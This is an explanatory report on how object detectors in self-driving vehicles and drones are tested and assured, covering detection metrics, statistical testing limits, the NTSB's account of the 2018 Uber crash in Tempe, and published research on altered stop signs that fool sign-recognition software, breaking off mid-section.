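# Safety assurance of object detectors in self-driving vehicles and drones

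## How object detectors work, how they fail and what assurance must show

An object detector is a learned program that marks objects in sensor data, giving each a box, a class name such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars and many drones use detectors that work on data from cameras, radar, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers train a detector on a large set of images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. They do not write the rule it uses to tell a cyclist from a signpost, so reviewers cannot check that rule line by line as they can in a conventional program. Safety assessors must therefore find other ways to establish how often a detector errs, in what circumstances, and whether the vehicle stays safe when it does.

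### From a camera frame to the brakes

A typical detector in the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family lays three grids over a camera frame scaled to 640 by 640 pixels. The grids have 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, and the detector computes a candidate box for every cell, using the finest grid for small objects and the coarsest for large ones. This produces 8,400 candidates, the figure that *TrackFlood* (2026), a paper on attacks against tracking software, gives for an image of this size. Older detectors worked in two stages, first generating candidate regions and then classifying and refining each one (*Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). One-stage detectors such as YOLO dropped the first stage to save time.

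Each candidate has a score for every class. In the original YOLO design, as described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the score represents the product of the probability that the cell contains any object, the probability of the class if it does, and the expected overlap between the predicted box and the true one. If these values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, the score is 0.54. A middling score can therefore come from doubt about whether an object is there, what it is or where it ends, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. The software then discards every candidate below a confidence threshold set by the developers, which removes most of the 8,400.

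Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object. Engineers measure how much two boxes overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Two squares of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and together cover 120, which gives an IoU of 0.67. *YOLO26* (2026) describes the usual way to remove duplicates, non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the next-highest box left. If a child is half hidden behind an adult, their boxes may overlap by more than the limit, and the software then deletes a correct detection. Some newer detectors don't need this step because they are trained to output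 one box per object. One of them, RT-DETR, outputs a fixed list of 300 predictions per image.

The detector's final output is a list of boxes for one instant, with no history. A tracker links detections over time into one moving object. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built a complete chain in a driving simulator, starting with a lidar detector, and published its settings in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. The chain dropped detections with a confidence below 0.3, treated boxes with an IoU above 0.2 as duplicates, and passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. It estimated an object's speed from its last two positions. The planner chose a path around the tracked objects, and a controller turned the path into steering and throttle. At 20 lidar sweeps a second, the four-frame rule alone adds a delay of a fifth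 of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres. In exchange, the rule keeps false detections that last only a frame or two from reaching the planner.

Many vehicles add a prediction step between the tracker and the planner to estimate where each object will go next. Perception, prediction, planning and control together make up the automated driving system. A perception error does not always affect how the vehicle moves. Most trackers keep tracking an object if its bounding box disappears for one frame, but they may end the track and lose the object's speed estimate if the box is missing for a second or more.

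### Counting errors

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes errors of state, such as underestimating a car's speed, from errors of existence and errors of class. An error of existence is either a missed detection (false negative), where the detector does not report an object that is present, or a false detection (false positive), where it reports an object that is not there. In an error of class, or misclassification, the detector finds an object but assigns it the wrong class.

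Before testers can count any of these, they need a rule for when a box matches a real object, and the choice of rule affects the counts. Schreier and colleagues required an IoU of at least 0.7. The shifted square above would fail that test, so the tester would record one missed detection and one false detection for a box that is nearly right. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) accept a match when the centres lie within 2 metres of each other. They concede that an object detected 2.1 metres off then counts as missed, although a real planner could handle the error.

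Precision and recall summarise the counts. Precision is the number of correct detections divided by all detections, correct and false. Recall is the number of correct detections divided by all real objects, detected and missed. Raising the confidence threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The table shows invented counts for one detector on a test set with 100 pedestrians.

| Confidence threshold | Correct | Missed | False | Precision | Recall |
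|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 60 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

False detections are also dangerous, so the top row is not automatically the safest choice. A car that brakes for an object that isn't there may be hit from behind. Kaul and colleagues describe one false detection that persisted for 19 seconds some 20 to 25 metres ahead of the vehicle. They estimate that the needless braking would have caused a cumulative speed loss of 7.2 metres per second, about 26 km/h. In their comparison of real systems, the balance between false and missed detections differed widely between designs. On nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, a chain that used lidar alone produced 36,239 false car tracks and missed 3,252 real ones, while a chain that combined lidar with cameras produced 3,440 false tracks and missed 3,865. Both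 ran at a threshold of 0.1, but each detector has its own confidence scale, so the same threshold does not represent the same trade-off between false and missed detections.

Average precision (AP) does not depend on choosing a single threshold. Testers sweep the threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. A detector that found every object with no false reports would score 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, and most publications report this figure.

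### What average precision leaves out

AP gives every object in range the same weight. As Kaul and colleagues point out, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Missing a child in front of the bumper also counts the same. This matters in practice. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found significantly higher miss rates for children than for adults in 30 of the 32 combinations, with an average difference of 20.14%. Children tend to have smaller bounding boxes, as do the pedestrians that detectors miss.

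A detector can miss children far more often than adults with little effect on its overall score if the test set contains few children. Suppose a test set holds 950 adults and 50 children, and a detector misses 10% of the adults and 30% of the children. Its overall recall is 0.89. If it detected children as reliably as adults, its recall would be 0.90, and most readers of a results table would probably overlook the difference.

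Several groups have tried to weight errors by how dangerous they are. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scores systems partly on how early they detect objects that could cause a collision. Of the four systems it compares, the one with the highest mAP (0.37) scored 0.47 for safety, while another with an mAP of 0.22 scored 0.58. Kaul and colleagues compute how hard the car would have to brake because of each error, and find that 65% to 93% of errors fall below their thresholds for a critical error. The remaining errors still overstate the danger because the filter leaves out lanes. On nuScenes, roughly 90% of the missed cars it classed as critical were not in the vehicle's path.

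It is hard to decide which objects matter for safety, especially when those objects are pedestrians. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested existing measures on simulated accidents. Time-to-collision, the classic measure, divides the distance to an object by the closing speed. It flagged only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical in the dataset. A new measure, which accounts for the fact that pedestrians can stop or turn at any moment, flagged 45%. A safety-weighted score based on either measure would still overlook more than half of the critical pedestrians.

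Developers can use AP to get a rough ranking of detectors. The best evidence for this comes from Schreier and colleagues, who ran 16 detectors (eight designs, each at two stages of training) through 36 simulated routes and compared AP with driving outcomes. AP had a correlation of 0.805 with the overall driving score and 0.903 with the number of collisions. A version that gives nearby objects more weight reached 0.955 for collisions. However, a correlation across detectors does not give a crash rate, and it cannot reveal that a generally good detector has one lethal blind spot. The study also used only one planner.

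A detector affects how the vehicle drives through the software that uses its output, and the size of the effect can differ from one planner to the next. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of all objects in the cameras' view, which amounts to a perfect detector. One planner completed 89.7% of the test drives without an at-fault collision, a rule violation or another failure, and the other completed 56.8%. In the same experiment, improving three real detectors helped the first planner in all three cases but the second in only two.

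### Rare, unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Test sets mostly contain ordinary traffic, but safety engineers worry about the other inputs. Three terms are used for these inputs, and each kind needs a different remedy. A rare input comes from the same conditions as the training data but occurs so seldom that the data may not include it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman compares this to a lottery, where a record of a million tickets will probably contain no grand prize, even though the grand prize exists and matters more than all the small ones. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile. Each kind of rare event is unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they create a substantial risk. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, doubts that any amount of data collection will capture them all.

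An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data. For a detector trained only on sunny images, rain is out of distribution even if it often rains where the car drives. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training images included neither rain nor construction zones. An input can also be out of distribution because it falls between two familiar conditions, such as a damp road when the training images show only dry and wet ones.

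Some scenes can cause trouble even when every object in them is familiar. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs, for example, are common in training sets. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the sign's pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. A detector could box and label all three objects correctly in both scenes, and the vehicle could still drive off at the wrong moment.

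An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the detector err, for instance by putting stickers on a sign. Some attacks cause delay rather than a wrong class. *TrackFlood* describes attacks that produce so many detections that the tracker falls behind, while the detector runs at its normal speed. For assurance, adversarial inputs differ from rare ones mainly because they have no natural frequency. Test drives can in principle estimate how often low sun occurs, but a person decides where and when a sticker appears, so a million miles without incident provide little evidence about what happens once someone places one.

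### What the safety argument has to contain

Developers cannot test a vehicle for every place on earth, so they first define its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. For snow, for example, they must either show that the detector works in it, or exclude it from the domain and show that the vehicle will detect snow and stop driving. Excluding snow requires a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs during operation and signals when the detector should not be trusted. The detector's confidence score is a poor substitute, because learned programs tend to be over-confident on the kinds of input missing from their training data. Developers also need evidence of how many real failures the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms.

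A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) shows how to extend this argument from the vehicle to the detector. It starts with the hazard that the car might hit someone at a crossing. To address this hazard, the perception software must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. This leads to a requirement that testers can measure: no box may exceed the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian by more than 10% in any dimension. Each step relies on assumptions about braking distance, other sensors and the planner. If one of them is false, the car can still be dangerous even when the detector passes every test.

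Two international standards each cover part of the safety problem for cars. ISO 26262 covers faults in electric and electronic systems, such as a short circuit in a camera's power supply, a corrupted memory cell or code that departs from its specification. Hoss and colleagues note that it fits detectors badly because it depends on engineers being able to specify every function in full, and the closest thing to a full specification for perception is the training set.

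A detector can miss a pedestrian with its hardware intact and its code running exactly as written. ISO 21448 deals with this kind of hazard, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It asks developers to look for triggering conditions, such as bad weather or poor reflections, that can bring out a weakness in the system. The preliminary version of 2019 was meant for driver assistance under constant human supervision and acknowledged that it would probably not suffice for more automation; ISO published the full standard in 2022. It sorts all possible scenarios into four areas:

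| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Tests have confirmed that the system copes. | Engineers must redesign the system or narrow its domain until the risk is acceptable. |
| **Unknown** | The system would cope, but nobody has tried. | The system would fail, and nobody knows it yet. |

Developers try to shrink both the known and the unknown unsafe areas. They search for unknown unsafe scenarios, which become known once found, and then fix the problems these reveal. The unknown unsafe area is the difficult one because nobody can list what it still contains. Standards give limited help with measuring it. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard built around the safety case, requires at least the rates of missed and false detections as evidence that perception works well enough. According to Hoss and colleagues, however, neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 prescribes how to run the tests.

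### How much failure-free testing can show

Statistics offers one way to limit what remains unknown. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, an unbroken run of successes would be a remarkable piece of luck, so a tester who observes one can rule out every *p* for which the chance of such a run is below 5%. The limit lies where

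(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 tests without failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%; after 3,000, it is about 0.1%. Medical researchers call this formula the rule of three and use it for drugs that have shown no side effects so far. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

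*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the limit. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe. To calculate that probability, an assessor has to state how much confidence the design deserved before testing. Zhao and colleagues' method lets the assessor state only part of that prior belief and then uses the least favourable case consistent with it.

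*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to whole vehicles. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same test would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million miles without a reported crash.

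These are minimum figures. One death during the test would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million, by the binomial formula that Kalra and Paddock give for tests with failures. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, would take about 11 billion miles. The required mileage also depends on the fatality rate for human drivers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as in the original calculation. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), which would raise the 275 million miles to about 303 million.

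Testing the detector alone is easier than measuring deaths per mile, because a car passes thousands of pedestrians for every serious crash. If the detector missed no one in 3,000 independent encounters, that would bound its miss rate at one in a thousand. But converting a miss rate into deaths per mile requires knowing how often a miss leads to a collision, which depends on the tracker, the planner, the other sensors and the speed of the car.

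The bound also holds only under conditions that road programmes seldom meet in full, such as the software staying the same. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a simpler safety check alongside the main driving software, notes that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles, and developers update their code constantly. Strictly, the mileage count restarts at zero with each new version, unless the developer can argue that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour.

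The tests must also come from real use, with each kind of situation appearing as often as it does there. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) stresses this against the common practice of deliberately choosing difficult scenarios. Such tests are good at provoking failures, but even a set that covers 100% of a list of scenarios leaves the remaining risk unknown, because the list does not include how often each scenario occurs. The bugs found this way may also not be the ones that matter. A study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Scenario tests can support an estimate of risk if the frequencies are known: if night-time crossings make up 2% of all encounters and the system fails in 1% of them, they add 0.02 percentage points to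 the overall failure rate. Those frequencies are hardest to obtain for the rare events that the tests were designed to cover.

Independence is the condition that detector tests violate most easily. In one second, a camera running at 30 frames per second takes 30 images of a pedestrian in the same coat and the same light, and a detector that finds the person in the first image will probably find them in the rest. A test set of 9,000 such frames may contain only 300 encounters. With *n* = 300, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1% per encounter, but a tester who used *n* = 9,000 would report a limit thirty times lower.

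## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian classified again and again

The order of frames within an encounter also matters, because the software behind the detector compares successive positions to predict where an object is going. That step failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster, identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

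### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the vehicle's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The SUV was in the right one of two through lanes, and the pedestrian was walking towards that lane from the left.

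| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
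| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Emergency; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Pause ends; alert sounds; gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

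The car slowed in the last two seconds before impact because it was approaching a right turn on its route. The NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown planned at 0.2 seconds before impact had begun before the operator took over. She braked 0.7 seconds after impact. Early news stories, such as one by KJZZ (2018), followed the NTSB's preliminary findings and put the first detection at 6 seconds before impact and the emergency at 1.3 seconds.

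### How a new class erased the path

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains how the software predicted an object's path. The software combined the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, with a goal based on its class and location. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the history and treated the object as new. Objects classed as "other" had no goal. The software assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

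The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its design did not account for jaywalking. It could still use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict a crossing, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Labelling Herzberg correctly in a few scattered frames would therefore not have helped.

A small example, based on the NTSB's road measurements and a constant walking speed, shows what the resets cost. The pedestrian was about 3 metres from the kerb of the median at 5.6 seconds and about 6 metres from it at 3.9 seconds, which gives a speed of 1.8 metres per second. The SUV's lane began about 10.2 metres from the kerb and ended at 14.3. A simple tracker with her full history would predict her position at the moment of impact as

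3.0 + 1.8 × 5.6 ≈ 13 metres,

which is inside the SUV's lane. A tracker that resets has only her latest position after each change of class, so it predicts that she will stay there.

| Seconds before impact | New class | Actual position | Prediction with reset | Prediction with history kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | 3.7 m | 3.7 m | 13 m |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | 5.5 m | 5.5 m | 13 m |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | 8.4 m | 8.4 m | 13 m |
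| 1.5 | Other | 10.4 m | 10.4 m | 13 m |

Like Uber's software, the tracker that resets does not place the pedestrian in the SUV's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact, when she has already stepped into it.

Position measurements contain errors, so a short history is nearly useless for estimating speed. If each position can be wrong by 0.2 metres, a speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart can be wrong by 4 metres per second, more than twice the pedestrian's walking speed. With positions a full second apart, the largest error falls to 0.4 metres per second. A tracker that kept its history would have had a full second of positions by 4.6 seconds before impact, enough to predict that she would end up in the SUV's lane or just beyond it.

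Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough without also correcting the goals the software assigned to objects. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the class had held long enough for the software to use some history, but it still predicted travel along the left lane, the usual goal for a vehicle or a bicycle.

### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The system gave the operator no audible alert when the pause began.

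After the pause, the car would brake hard only if the software calculated that this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, even though hard braking could have saved a life by reducing the impact speed.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, stopping at the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared would have taken 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres, so the software could no longer prevent the crash within its limits. Even without the pause, the jerk limit would have kept the brakes from reaching full force in time, and the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

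The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better than Uber's software. In a simulation by Volvo, it started braking 1.4 seconds before the actual impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

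Uber had arranged for the Volvo system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

### Testing frames and testing sequences

Every class in the timeline was wrong, so a test on single frames could have exposed the misclassification if the test set had included people pushing bicycles across a road at night. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) describes an early test of this kind. Researchers ran an off-the-shelf YOLO detector on video of the crash, and it found the pedestrian about one second before impact. Uber's system had detected her much earlier and failed in how it used the detections, but the researchers assumed it had not detected her and expected Uber to reveal why.

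Single-frame scores don't measure how often the class changes. Suppose detectors A and B each label a cyclist correctly in 40 of 50 frames recorded over five seconds, so both score 80%. A is wrong only in the first ten frames, while B is wrong in every fifth frame. If the tracker resets at every change of class, it gets four seconds of unbroken history from A but at most 0.4 seconds from B.

Testers can write a requirement for the whole sequence instead. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, use the Tempe crash to argue for such requirements. One requires that an object receive a class within one second of its first detection and keep it until it disappears. If that is too strict, testers can require the right class in at least four of every five frames. In their example from KITTI, a public driving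 dataset, a detector relabelled a cyclist as a pedestrian within a tenth of a second.

In Tempe, the change from "other" to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds would have violated the strict version. A program can check for such violations without human labels because it only compares the detector's outputs with each other. It must match detections by position, because with a tracker that treats every reclassified object as new, each object would appear to keep its class until it vanished.

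A detector can classify an object consistently and still be wrong. If it had classified Herzberg as a vehicle throughout, it would have met the strict requirement, and the software would have predicted that she would move along the left lane. To catch that error, testers have to run recordings of people crossing mid-block through the detector, tracker and path predictor together, and compare each predicted path with the one the person took.

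Lyft's test cars also reclassified road users while observing them. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that this happened to 2.1% of all road users in a dataset from the cars. Most changes were to or from "unknown", but 14,500 road users were switched between two known classes. Smoothing the classifications by taking the majority class over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of the switches, because most of the errors lasted longer.

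Ivanovic and colleagues instead gave the path predictor the probability of every class, so it could account for an object being either a bicycle or a pedestrian. This improved predictions when the class was uncertain. However, the method depends on well-calibrated probabilities, and Lyft's detector gave its top class an average probability above 90%, even for objects whose classification changed.

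Drone software can also produce unstable labels. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested programs that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and found that 16% to 29% of pixels changed label between consecutive sampled frames. Some of these changes came from the drone's movement. Correcting for it lowered one program's average share of changed pixels across five scenes from 30% to 26%.

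### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it. The street lighting was good enough for an attentive driver to see the pedestrian, and the NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

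People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable, an effect researchers call automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events, but after that the driver did both jobs. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, usually doing so after a report of a possible violation. They found phone use in the footage they reviewed, and between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy.

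The company also knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, which its software did not account for. Its training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they had met jaywalkers during test drives. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving division had a technical system-safety team but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan.

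The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against operator complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. A system under development could be expected to have an unstable classifier, but the NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage that known limitation with other layers of protection.

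### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision, and raised the jerk limit. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

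Uber went back to putting two people in each test car. A camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The company also set up an independent safety department and began building a formal safety management system, a process it expected to take four to five years.

At the NTSB's request, Uber assessed how the changes would have affected the crash. It replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018, which classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new software also included other changes, so the replay cannot show which one made the difference. It covered only one scene, which the engineers already knew. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but it had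 tested only at speeds up to 25 mph, below the 45 mph limit on the road in Tempe.

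## Altered stop signs tried on production cars

Security researchers who study deliberate attempts to mislead cars usually target traffic sign recognition, the function that finds road signs in camera images and shows them on the dashboard. According to manufacturers' websites and manuals, at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer it. Since 2017, researchers have shown repeatedly that stickers or printed patterns can make software miss a stop sign or mistake it for another sign, but they mostly tested academic software rather than the systems in cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three of the published attacks on four production cars. Of the 30 combinations they tested, two worked every time and 28 never did.

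### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), which appeared at a major computer vision conference in 2018. They computed a pattern of black and white stickers and put it on a real stop sign, aiming to make a classifier label the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. A classifier gives one label to a whole image and, unlike a detector, does not search the image for objects. The classifier they attacked covered 17 types of American sign and labelled 91% of ordinary test images correctly.

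The classifier labelled the altered sign as a speed limit in every photograph, taken from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The group then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. They repeated the experiment with a classifier trained on German signs and the American stop sign. This classifier labelled the altered sign as an 80 km/h limit in 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the sampled frames.

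The result understandably became famous, since the stickers were cheap and looked like ordinary graffiti, any driver could still see a stop sign, and the error could send a car straight through a junction. No self-driving car took part in the experiment, although news reports in 2017 warned that stickers could confuse such cars. The moving car carried only a smartphone, and the researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before passing it to the classifier. When they cropped less precisely, the classifiers output the intended speed limit only 70% and 60% of the time, although they still gave a wrong label in at least 90% of cases.

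In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that the cropping had made the attack much easier. They ran the group's own images and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, and both found the altered signs about as well as normal ones. A closely cropped sign always has roughly the same size and position in the image. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are never exact, so the pattern shifts and changes scale within the box as the car approaches. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a pattern that could survive these changes, not that it was impossible.

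In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed patterns that made a stop sign disappear from the output of the YOLO v2 detector. YOLO v2 computes 1,805 candidate boxes for each image, and it misses the sign only if the sign's score stays below the detection threshold in every one. The group tested stickers and a poster covering the whole sign. They also ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not designed the patterns for. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

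| Detector | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 58.9% | 18.9% | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The lower row is more relevant to cars on the market. Manufacturers keep their software secret, so an attacker has to compute a pattern on a publicly available model and hope that it also works on the car. Researchers call this a transfer attack. Outdoors, the stickers' success rate fell from 63.5% on the detector they were designed for to 18.9% on another. Each figure comes from a few seconds of video, between 209 and 249 frames, filmed within 30 feet of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the patterns would affect a complete vehicle, which would normally base its decisions on many frames.

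### A first production car

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. They altered speed limit signs so that software would read a different limit. They then drove a production car past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert and recorded its sign recognition output from the car's internal network.

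About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The group had chosen the printed signs as the most promising of about 1,500 designs, using a screen, a camera and a separate classifier, so the 40% is a poor guide to how often an unselected design would work. The results suggest that someone with time to search can find a sign that works reliably on a given model of car.

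Morgulis and colleagues also scored attacks differently from later work. They counted an attack as a failure if the car showed no sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign can be a reasonable defence. With a stop sign, however, showing no sign would be the dangerous outcome. They counted an attack as a success if the recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain.

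### Thirty combinations on a car park roof

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which car they left out or which results belong to which car. Car 1 recognises stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognise speed limit signs, and car 2 recognises both, which gives five combinations of car and sign type.

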